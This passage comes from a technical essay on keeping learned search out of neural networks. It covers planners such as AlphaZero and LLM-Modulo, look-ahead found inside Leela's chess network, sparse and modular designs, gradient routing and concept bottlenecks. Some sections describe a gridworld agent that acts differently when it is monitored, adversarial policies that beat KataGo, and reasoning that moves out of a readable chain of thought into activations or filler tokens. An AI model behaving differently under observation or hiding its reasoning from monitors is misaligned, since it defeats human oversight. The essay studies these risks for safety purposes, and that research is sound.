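$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+k\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ the value the network predicted, $\boldsymbol\pi$ the share of visits each move received and $\mathbf p$ the network's move probabilities. The last term penalizes large parameters $\theta$, with strength $k$. The middle term trains the network to predict where the search will spend its visits.

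### What people can inspect and change

Each node in AlphaZero's search tree is an actual board position, so a person can see which lines the program examined, how often it tried each one and what value it assigned. The operator can change the number of simulations and, to some extent, the objective. A programmer can forbid a move immediately, but changing what counts as winning requires retraining the network, because its value estimates would still predict wins under the old definition.

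Later systems made the search tree harder to read. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which searches with a learned model of the game instead of its rules. The nodes of its search tree are internal states of a network, so a person can read the sequence of moves and the values, but not the positions that the network predicts.

At the other extreme, people can write the evaluation as well. According to Silver and colleagues, the 2016 version of the chess program Stockfish scored a position by adding up hand-designed features, such as king safety, each multiplied by a weight. A sum of this kind cannot contain a hidden search. Stockfish relied on examining 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000, but it lost their 100-game match without winning a game.

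### Planners beyond board games

Several proposals extend the idea to tasks with no written rules. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun described an agent with a learned world model that predicts the results of possible actions. A planner looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. Designers fix the basic costs, such as a penalty for damage, but a learned critic estimates the costs beyond the planner's horizon. The designers' control over the objective therefore depends on how accurate the world model and the critic are.

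Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo in 2024. A language model suggests a plan, external verifiers check it, and any faults they find go into the next prompt. This repeats until the verifiers accept a plan or the system runs out of attempts. An accepted plan can still be wrong if the verifiers have incomplete information. For example, a verifier for delivery routes might confirm that every parcel arrives but miss a bridge closure that isn't on its map. The language model may also still search internally while it writes each suggestion.

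AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better computer programs. Language models suggest changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and an evolutionary algorithm selects programs to build on. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous method. People can read the code that computes the score, so the objective is unusually clear, but the approach works only for tasks that a program can score.

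In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" instead of an agent. It would develop theories to explain data and use them to answer questions, with an explicit estimate of its uncertainty. It could help researchers, or serve as a guardrail that blocks another system's action if the estimated risk of harm is too high. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop it. Such a system leaves the choice of actions to people or other software, but nearly all of its predictions come from training. Searching internally might help a network answer difficult questions, so the system could learn to search even without an external goal.

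"Guaranteed safe AI" puts most of the burden on checking. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines it as a system with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model

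The world model can leave out details, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. If it does, the guarantee holds whether or not the network searches, because the verifier would reject a harmful plan from any source. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach among its priorities but notes that such world models "remain challenging to construct".

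The consensus also describes replacing the network in some tasks with formally verified code that does what the network has learned to do. This will not work for every task, just as a physicist can usually write a program for a method she has discovered for steering a rocket, but not for how she recognizes her mother's face.

### Does a planner make internal search unnecessary?

The argument that an external planner discourages a network from learning its own search depends on diminishing returns. Suppose a system starts with a 40% error rate, and each ten bits of search halve it. Without a planner, a network that learns to do ten bits of search internally cuts the rate to 20%, a drop of 20 percentage points. If a planner already supplies 30 bits, the rate is down to 5%, and the same internal search lowers it by only 2.5 points. Suppose training could instead use that effort for tuning that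 removes five points of error without the planner, or three with it. Training would then favour internal search only in the system without a planner.

However, internal search can also make a planner more effective. The planner calls the network in every simulation, so a network that looks two moves ahead internally gives the planner better value estimates and better moves to try throughout the tree. Internal search might therefore be more beneficial with a planner than without one.

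A more serious problem is that designers often don't train the network on the performance of the whole system. AlphaZero's network has to predict the search's visit counts and the game's result, and a stronger planner doesn't make either easier to predict. It may make the visit counts harder to predict without looking ahead, because the planner finds more moves whose merits appear only later. According to *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), MuZero's network also learns to predict the policy that the search produces. This kind of training rewards a network for reproducing the results of a search in a single pass.

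### Look-ahead inside Leela

The strongest evidence against relying on a planner comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the program's network without the tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that represents each square of the board separately. Its developers trained it on the results of an earlier version's tree searches.

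Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a smaller version did not. These puzzles were therefore more likely to require looking ahead. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

Their first test was activation patching. They changed a position slightly, in a way that affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected the smaller network's. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the network's processing of the original. Doing this in layer 10 for the third move's destination square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the changed square, averaged only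 0.55.

They also found an attention head, a component that passes information between squares, that often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Blocking this connection, a single number among about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. They then trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random parameters.

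This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. But Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play in each puzzle. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, and looking ahead along one is not enough to count as learned search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of such comparison. He selected 609 puzzles in which the network was about evenly split between two good lines of play. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as expected if it were comparing the two. In longer puzzles, he found information about moves up to the seventh, though it was weak by that point. Cruz cautions that he could not tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

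A network can also look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move the same network would have chosen after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer had the solution but the final output did not. Look-ahead worked much as it did in the solved puzzles, but the last layers favoured safer play, and the solution often required a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the activations at one layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

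The tree search usually corrects this mistake. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, it devoted an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. The network's value estimates were also higher for the position after that move in 97% of cases. A planner can therefore get a better decision from a network than the network's first choice would suggest. But testing this network for look-ahead by watching its moves could underestimate what it computes.

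The Leela studies show that an external search does not prevent a network from learning look-ahead. The search may still reduce it, but none of the studies tested this by comparing Leela with a similar network trained without a planner. The training method may matter more than the planner, since Leela's network learned to imitate search results. A network trained only to predict the rules of a game might benefit less from look-ahead.

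### One language model, two kinds of search

Developers can also deliberately move a search into a network. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on text records of chess and three other board games. The model could write out the position after a move, list the legal moves and estimate the chance of winning with each.

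The external planner was a tree search like AlphaZero's, connected to the model. In chess, the model also kept track of the board, so the search didn't need a separate program to apply the rules. Each position in the tree was text, so people could read it, unlike MuZero's internal states. With 2,000 simulations per move, the model's estimated chess rating rose from 2923 to 3209.

For internal planning, the researchers converted search trees into text and trained the model to write similar trees before choosing a move. The trees were up to three moves deep, with two to five moves at each point. Afterwards the model could do the whole search in one response, without a planner. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and it played better when asked for larger trees. In one example, it initially preferred a losing move and found the only winning one while writing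 the tree.

This result shows that training on records of an external search can effectively teach a model to search internally. The internal search was intentional and readable, so the result is not evidence that a model would hide one. A developer who uses a planner to keep search out of a network should still be careful about training later versions on the planner's records, or on answers it helped produce. Further training could then shorten the written search tree until much of the search took place in the network's activations.

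### How a learned part can mislead the planner

A planner looks for plans that score well, and some plans score well only because the evaluation is wrong. Suppose all the available plans are equally good, but the evaluation adds a normally distributed random error to each score, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the top-scoring plan will be overrated by about 1.5 points if there are ten plans, 3.2 if there are a thousand, and 4.9 if there are a million.

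Rare, large errors are more dangerous. If the evaluation is badly wrong about one plan in 100,000, a planner that considers 100 plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. A planner that considers a million will almost certainly find one and may choose it. Increasing the planner's search budget can therefore make a system less safe even if the network doesn't change.

AlphaZero has some protection against this. It averages values over many positions, so one wrong value has limited influence, and the results of its games correct the network during training. But *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a program that trains only against its current self can overfit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program with a design like AlphaZero's. The opponent won more than 97% of its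 games against KataGo, though it was not a strong Go player in general. KataGo's tree search did not make up for the errors in its network.

The network also influences which plans the planner evaluates. Suppose it gives a good move a probability of only 0.001. With $c=1$, the move's exploration bonus is still only 0.045 after 2,000 simulations. If an untried move starts with an average value of 0 and another move has an average of 0.10, the search never tries the good move in those simulations. A harmful objective in the network could keep options out of the tree this way, and the only sign in the tree would be a low probability.

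Schultz and colleagues partly address this by mixing the model's probabilities with equal probabilities for all legal moves. If the equal probabilities get 10% of the weight and there are 30 legal moves, the neglected move's probability rises to about 0.004 and its bonus to 0.19, so the search would try it. AlphaZero adds random noise to the probabilities for a similar reason. Neither method helps if the network undervalues the resulting position.

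Some errors come from the learned model of the world. In the chess experiments by Schultz and colleagues, the planner discarded any response in the wrong format, but it could not detect a correctly formatted description of the wrong board. The model updated the board correctly in 99.6% of unusual, randomly generated positions. At that rate, a search with 2,000 updates would produce about eight wrong boards. On ordinary puzzles, the model made almost no such errors.

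Training a separate predictor of the objective does not fully solve the problem either. It works for the case of the lamp and the button, because the training data show when the reward arrives. But in the earlier example of the red doors, a predictor trained only on red doors might still predict a reward for anything red. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the training data do not determine what a learned objective will be in new situations, and a strong planner is particularly likely to find such situations.

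A readable search tree also doesn't explain the values in it. It might show that the program rejected a move because the resulting position had a value of −0.9, but not why the network gave it that value. Leela's preference for safe play was not visible in a list of moves and values, and Sandmann and colleagues found it by examining the network's layers.

### Reducing the risks and checking the result

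A designer can make the planner less sensitive to evaluation errors by using the evaluation's uncertainty. The model that Schultz and colleagues trained predicts a range of possible chances of winning for each move. For one bishop sacrifice, it gave substantial probability to a low, an even and a high chance. They used the average, but a cautious planner could use a figure near the bottom of the range. That planner would also reject some good sacrifices, and the method only works if the model is uncertain where it is wrong. For limits that must hold, a hand-written verifier is safer than a learned penalty if people can state the limits precisely.

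The designer can also give the network less reason to search. The network can be trained on the results of actions instead of the planner's choices, although predicting distant results may still reward looking ahead. The designer can also use a smaller network and run more simulations, which is closer to Stockfish's design. The smaller version of Leela could not solve the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, which suggests that it looked ahead less well.

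The builder can test whether this worked by running the network without its planner and repeating the patching and probing experiments on puzzles that a weaker network fails. Checking the intermediate layers would also reveal solutions that the final output discards. The most informative experiment would train three matched networks: one to imitate the planner, one to predict results only, and one to play without any planner. If the second network showed less look-ahead than the first, that would suggest that training a network to imitate the planner increases look-ahead. If the second showed less than the third, that would support the argument that planners reduce learned search.

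The planner needs its own tests. The builder can run the planner's chosen plans in a safe environment at several search budgets and compare the predicted scores with the real ones. If the gap grows with the budget, the planner is probably exploiting errors, and the builder should limit the budget or improve the evaluation. Forcing the planner to examine moves that the network rates as very unlikely would show whether the network had been excluding good options. The builder should also change a hand-written cost function and see whether the plans change to match. If they don't, a learned part may be determining the decisions, and the system is not pursuing the objective in the code.

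## Building modular and transparent networks

A designer can also divide the network into parts with separate jobs, or restrict its connections so that people can trace them. This might prevent the network from searching, because a search needs options, predictions of their results and a way to evaluate them, and no single part would have all three. A clear structure may also make it easier for people to find a search if the network does contain one. The evidence for this second benefit is better, though it comes mostly from tasks that need no search.

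### Three harmless modules

Suppose a cart on a track follows plans of ten moves, each of which is left, right or stay. There are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ plans. A designer builds three modules:

- The proposer takes a plan and lists the 20 plans that differ from it in one move.
- The predictor takes a plan and gives the cart's final position.
- The scorer takes a position and gives a number, which is higher the further right the cart is.

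None of these modules can choose a plan, because the proposer does not rank its proposals, the predictor does not compare its predictions, and the scorer has no information about where each move leads.

The designer then connects them in a loop, with a rule that keeps the best-scoring plan so far and passes it back to the proposer. The loop starts with a plan of ten stays, and each round changes one stay to a move to the right. After ten rounds and 200 predictions, the loop has found the only plan that takes the cart ten places to the right. Picking one plan out of 59,049 is almost 16 bits of optimization.

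The connected system is an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which applies to the whole network and does not require a separate agent inside it. They give the example of TreeQN, an agent that estimates each action's value using a built-in tree search over predicted states. They suggest that an ordinary network could learn a similar algorithm if it were flexible enough.

Separating the functions therefore doesn't prevent search unless the designer also controls the connections between them. Without the connection back to the proposer, the system could only choose among the original plan and its 20 variants, which is about 4.4 bits of selection. Without the scorer's output, it could not select a plan, but it would be much less useful.

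Each module also has to keep its intended function during training. If training rewards the proposer when its plans score well, the proposer may learn to predict and evaluate plans itself. The designer could train each module separately, so that no gradient from the final score reaches the other two, but then the modules could not learn to compensate for each other's errors. The training data also matter, since Leela's network learned to look ahead by training on the results of tree searches.

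### Do ordinary networks form modules?

Some modular structure appears without any special training. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats a network as a graph in which each neuron is a point and each connection has a strength equal to the absolute value of its weight. An algorithm then looks for groups of neurons that are strongly connected to each other and weakly connected to the rest of the network.

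*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) applied this approach to image classifiers and found that trained networks were typically easier to divide into groups than untrained ones. To check whether training produced this result just by making some weights much larger than others, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer. The trained networks were often still easier to divide than the shuffled ones. The researchers also investigated encouraging grouping by adding a term to the training loss or by starting from weights that already form groups.

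However, a group of strongly connected neurons need not have a single function. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) cautions that modularity in graph theory differs from modularity in engineering, where each part has a function. The graph-theory measure can also miss real structure. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) found that it often fails to distinguish a network that reuses several separate sub-functions from one with a single dense sub-function. This could be a serious problem when checking a network for search, because a search reuses the same predictor for every option.

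### Sparse weights and small circuits

In an ordinary transformer, one concept may be spread over many neurons, and each neuron may take part in many unrelated calculations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this by leaving each neuron only a few connections. They trained small models on Python code, and after every training step they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

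For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. Each task required the model to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They gave each node in the network (a neuron, for example) a switch that could fix it at its average activation, and trained the switches to keep errors low while leaving as few nodes active as possible. At the same error, the circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Each circuit could do its task with the rest of the network switched off, and switching off only the circuit severely damaged performance.

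The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. The circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal from opening brackets over the whole text, then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. Because a long list dilutes this average, Gao and colleagues predicted that the full model would fail to close long nested lists correctly. It did fail, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Their correct prediction of an unfamiliar failure is good evidence that they had understood the circuit.

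*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to individual weights. It reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. But one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so understanding its role in one task may not reveal its role in another.

These results are evidence only that simple behaviour can be made visible. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. None of the 20 tasks requires comparing plans. Even for these tasks, the circuits did not fully pass a stricter test, in which every supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it has on ordinary text. The researchers expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable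 models to be extremely large, and acknowledge that some behaviour may have no simple description.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because current chips work best on dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

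Another option, which takes less compute, is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In an early test, the researchers edited the sparse model's record of which type of quotation mark had opened a string, then carried the change across a bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other type. They suggest building a bridged sparse model for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or goal-seeking. This seems the most promising way to use sparsity to detect search inside a network, because the developer could still deploy the ordinary model.

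### Why sparsity might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that sparse connections and weight-sharing (using the same weights in several places) push training towards compressed solutions, and therefore perhaps towards search. A formula from Gao and colleagues supports this link between sparsity and compression. Specifying which $L_0$ of a network's $N$ weights are nonzero takes roughly $L_0\log N$ bits, so limiting $L_0$ works much like limiting the length of a program.

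Whether the limit favours search may depend on whether the network can reuse its layers. As an invented example, suppose that stored responses to a task need 4,000 nonzero weights, and that one round of proposing, predicting and scoring needs 600.

| Solution | Nonzero weights | Fits a limit of 5,000? | Fits a limit of 3,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | 4,000 | Yes | No |
| Ten rounds of search, each in its own layers | 6,000 | No | No |
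| Ten rounds of search in the same layers | 600 | Yes | Yes |

In an ordinary transformer, each round of search needs its own weights, so sparsity penalizes a long search as well as a large store of answers. A looped transformer reuses the same weights for every round, so combining sparsity with looping could strongly favour search, even though each measure might look harmless alone. Gao and colleagues did not test for this. Designers who use sparse weights to make search visible should check whether sparsity also makes search more common.

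### Routing what a network learns

Gradient routing lets a designer choose where in a network particular training data have their effect. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by replacing a layer's activations $a$ during training with

$$m\odot a+(1-m)\odot\operatorname{stop}(a).$$

Here $m$ is a mask, usually of ones and zeros, that the designer sets for each piece of data, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The stop function passes a value forward but blocks the gradient on the way back. The two terms add up to $a$, so the output doesn't change, but the network learns only through the activations where the mask is 1.

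Cloud and colleagues make an ability removable by adding extra neurons, routing the relevant data to them, and deleting them after training. They tested a related procedure on a language model with 700 million parameters, routing 20 words and word fragments related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. After deleting these neurons, they trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair general damage. They then tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training it on two relevant documents. The table shows how much the model's loss rose above its original level.

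| Test text | After deleting the neurons | After repair and attempted restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Hazardous biology, without the 20 routed tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Deleting the neurons at first hurt the model's performance on ordinary text even more than on biology, so the model apparently relied on them for general purposes too. The lasting damage was mostly to biology, and it extended well beyond the routed tokens.

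Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for a region's tendency to learn more than the designer routes to it. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension, which also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Absorption is useful when labels are incomplete. When the researchers had labelled only some of the relevant stories in a children's story dataset, routing removed a small model's knowledge of forests more thoroughly than filtering did. But the designer cannot tell from the routing alone what a region has learned.

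The experiment closest to learned search used a small grid with two destinations, a diamond and a ghost. The agent was supposed to go to the diamond, but only some episodes were labelled with the destination it reached. The agent could tell which squares were monitored. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost when monitored and to go to a nearby ghost when not. Cloud and colleagues instead used two modules, one for each destination, and routed the learning from each labelled episode to the module for the destination reached. They then used only the diamond module to steer the agent. With labels for 5% of squares, this worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as many.

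This put two goals in separate modules, but it did not divide the process of reaching them, since each module could guide the agent to its destination by itself. To confine search to one region of the network, a designer would need to know which data cause the network to learn to search. As with filtering, identifying those data is much harder than identifying the data related to virology or a particular destination.

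### Passing information through named concepts

In a network with a concept bottleneck, one part learns to predict concepts that people have chosen, using labels in the training data, and another part calculates the answer from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the method for classifiers in 2020. A fixed list of concepts rarely contains everything a model needs, so later designs add a second channel for information the list leaves out.

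Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, applies this design at a much larger scale. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how an automated system labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the model chooses a token, a concept module rewrites its hidden state as

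$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,$$

where $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of vectors for known concepts, $\hat u$ is the same for unknown concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The last step is linear, so the score for each possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three sources. Besides predicting text, training rewards the model for recognizing the labelled concepts, putting what they miss into the unknown channel, and keeping the two channels from duplicating each other.

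A variable can carry information that its label doesn't describe. For example, a variable called "sports" might also encode gender, which would make its name misleading even though its measured effect on the output would be correct. Madsen and colleagues reduce this risk by sometimes replacing the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones during training, especially at the start. But their penalty on duplication detects only linear relationships. If a known variable takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and an unknown one is its square, their covariance is zero even though the first completely determines the second.

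Concept contribution, the main measure of transparency, can be high even when concepts with human labels account for little of a token's score. Madsen and colleagues define it as the share of the score that comes from known and unknown concepts together, using absolute values. If the known concepts contribute 2, the unknown ones 7 and the remainder 1, the concept contribution is 90%, but the known concepts, which are the ones with human labels, account for only 20%. A builder should report the two shares separately.

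The position of the bottleneck matters more than its accuracy for detecting search. Steerling's concepts come after all the transformer layers, so the model could compare several plans in those layers and pass on only the result. The concepts might show that an answer is about chess, but not which moves the model rejected. Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that people can understand the whole model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes codebook features, which replace a network's hidden states with combinations of a few vectors from a learned list. This could expose intermediate steps deeper inside the model, although people would still have to work out what each vector means.

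The concept module makes up only about 4% of Steerling's parameters. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), claims performance within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. In the later paper, Madsen and colleagues report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used roughly two to 16 times as much computation. They also trained smaller models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computation, and report that its overhead stayed small and did not grow with scale. These are the developer's own results, but they suggest that naming the concepts behind an output adds far less overhead than making every connection sparse, though it also reveals much less about how the model reached that output.

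### What a builder would measure

A builder who claims that a circuit explains some behaviour should state how much of it the circuit reproduces. One way is to calculate

$$\frac{L_0-L_c}{L_0-L_f},$$

where $L_f$ is the full network's loss on the task, $L_c$ is the loss with only the circuit active, and $L_0$ is now the loss from guessing. On a task with two equally likely answers, guessing gives a loss of 0.69. If the full network has a loss of 0.05 and the circuit 0.15, the circuit explains 84% of the improvement over guessing. The builder should include tasks that reward planning, and check separately the cases that the circuit gets wrong, since the network might search only in those. The circuit should also predict how the full network behaves on unfamiliar inputs, as it did for long lists.

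Removing a module tests whether it does the job the builder intended. If the cart still reaches the right-hand end after the builder disables the scorer, some other part must be evaluating plans or storing good ones. The builder should also measure the damage to unrelated tasks, compare it with the effect of removing a random part of the same size, and see how quickly further training restores the ability. In the virology experiment, measuring only the loss on biology would have missed the larger initial damage to performance on ordinary text.

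The performance gap is meaningful only if the ordinary network gets the same amount of computation for training and use. Comparing Steerling with models that had more computation can make its architecture seem to reduce performance more than it may. Comparing a sparse model with an ordinary one of equal ability ignores the extra computation the sparse model needs, which can be up to a thousandfold. The builder should also run the tests for learned search on both networks, because a transparent network may search more than the ordinary one it replaces.

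## Checking whether optimization was removed or moved

When a designer restricts one part of a system, training may shift the optimization to another part. An agent with little time to compute before each move might make extra moves, and a language model that loses reward for long reasoning might do more of it in its activations. This displacement can be an improvement if the new location is easier to inspect, but a designer who measures only the restricted part will wrongly conclude that the optimization was prevented.

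### Into the weights

A time penalty is supposed to move work from the running network into rules of thumb stored in its weights. Graves's test with chains of logic gates is still the best evidence that this happens, but it is indirect.

A network's weights can hold a faster search as well as rules of thumb. The Leela chess network, for example, learned from the results of tree searches and looks ahead within a single forward pass. A network that needs more training but then uses less computation per answer may therefore have stored either rules of thumb or a more compact search. The designer needs to test its activations to tell which.

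### Into the environment

The Sokoban network described earlier, the DRC, runs its layers three times before each move, so it can get more computation by making more moves. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes paces, returning to the same square without touching a box. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step and earns 10 for finishing a level. Four steps of pacing therefore lose 0.4 points but give the network 12 more passes, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about 4 percentage points.

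The researchers recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, and most began within the first five steps. On hard levels, they compared steps inside cycles with steps at the same point in other episodes. The probe that reads the agent's plan for the boxes had an F1 score of 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% elsewhere, so the agent tended to pace when its plan was poor. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them.

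A poor plan has more room to improve, so these figures don't prove that the agent paces to think. The interventions are better evidence. Making the network wait for six steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also stopped the agent just before a cycle and made it wait for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original path for 30 steps or more, about the length of a typical solution.

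They also retrained the network with an option to stand still, which carried a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent stood still instead of pacing, while the total number of steps spent on both stayed roughly constant. The comparison was imperfect because success on medium levels varied between 60% and 70%, and some cycles were probably accidents. Even so, the agent seems to have learned to use a certain amount of computation, in whichever form was penalized less.

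A limit on passes per move therefore does not limit passes per level. To measure the displacement directly, a researcher could train networks with one, two and three passes per move and see whether a tighter limit leads to more pacing.

### Into text, tools and repeated attempts

Limits on opaque serial depth are meant to push search into the chain of thought. Schultz and colleagues showed that a model can search there by training one to write out search trees. A model with tools can also pass the search to another program, such as a route planner. Developers can add search by sampling several answers and keeping the best. Choosing one answer out of 16 adds four bits of selection, even if the model didn't search while writing any of them.

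Work can also move within a response. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, Julian H, RohanS and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems with a token budget that shrank during training. The model came to outline its calculations in its reasoning section and carry them out in the answer, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have missed the calculations themselves.

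### From text back into activations

Written reasoning can also move out of sight. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, began with models that wrote out their steps before answering. They then removed the steps from the training examples a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning. If $x$ is the question, $z_1,\ldots,z_m$ the tokens of the written steps and $y$ the answer, the loss after removing $s$ tokens is

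$$-\log P_\theta(y,z_{s+1},\ldots,z_m\mid x).$$

For $12\times34$, the full steps are $48+360$. By the last stage, the model has to answer 408 without writing any steps. The table compares the results with those of models that never learned to write steps. The last column gives the share of the improvement from written steps that remained after the steps were removed.

| Model and task | Accuracy without steps (%) | With written steps (%) | After removal (%) | Improvement kept (%) |
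|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, multiplying two nine-digit numbers | 0 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-2 Small, school word problems | 13 | 41 | 30 | 61 |
| GPT-2 Medium, school word problems | 17 | 44 | 35 | 67 |
| Mistral 7B, school word problems | 38 | 68 | 51 | 43 |
| Phi-3 3.8B, school word problems | 28 | 74 | 31 | 7 |

The model cannot have memorized the multiplication answers, because there are about $8\times10^{17}$ pairs of nine-digit numbers and it trained on 808,000 examples. It must have learned to do in its 12 layers the computation that previously took about 246 written tokens.

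The method has limits. On seven-digit multiplication, training worked when the researchers removed eight tokens per pass through the data but failed when they removed 16. On nine-digit multiplication, one of two runs that differed only in their random seed failed. With 11-digit numbers, the model still needed some of the steps, but a version with some steps removed was right more than 70% of the time and ran four times as fast.

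*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies a similar method on parity, the task of deciding whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Computing the parity of 16 bits one written result at a time takes 15 steps, but a network can combine the bits in pairs, keep combining the results in pairs, and finish in four rounds. The paper's training schedule removes the written steps in growing batches that match these rounds. A long chain of written steps may therefore need much less serial depth than its length suggests, so limiting a network's depth will not always force it to write the steps out.

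Multiplication and parity both follow a fixed procedure that doesn't involve comparing options, so these results show that calculation can move into activations, but they don't show that search can. Deng and colleagues mention a closer case, Searchformer, which learned to imitate the search algorithm A* and then trained on shorter records of its own searches. Afterward, it searched in fewer steps than its original training examples, but it still wrote out each step.

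Even visible tokens may not contain a model's reasoning. In work by Jacob Pfau and colleagues, transformers used meaningless filler tokens in place of written steps. The tokens gave the models extra computation, but a reader could not learn from them what the models had computed.

### What length penalties do to readable reasoning

Developers rarely remove reasoning steps one by one, but they often penalize length, which does not necessarily move the reasoning elsewhere. When Julian H and colleagues gave their model a budget of 50 tokens for every problem, it mostly stopped doing useful calculations and adjusted its text to hit exactly 50 tokens. With a shrinking budget, accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. They found no good example of reasoning that had become unreadable but still worked. In these experiments, tight budgets seem to have removed computation and the ability that depended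 on it.

A milder penalty may only remove unnecessary text. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports that accuracy in mathematics and programming peaks at an intermediate length, so a model can write less without losing accuracy or moving any work elsewhere. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) point out that a shorter text may also mean only that the model stopped sooner, so they compare runs on the same question at matched reasoning lengths.

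The effect on readability depends on what one expects a reader to learn from the text. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three reasoning models with three kinds of length pressure: a hard limit, a target length in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other answers to the same problem. Their first measure asks how much a model's reasoning on one case helps other models predict its answer to a similar case. If $a_{\text{no}}$ is the accuracy of these predictions without the reasoning and $a_{\text{cot}}$ the accuracy with it, the score is

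$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}}-a_{\text{no}}}{1-a_{\text{no}}}.$$

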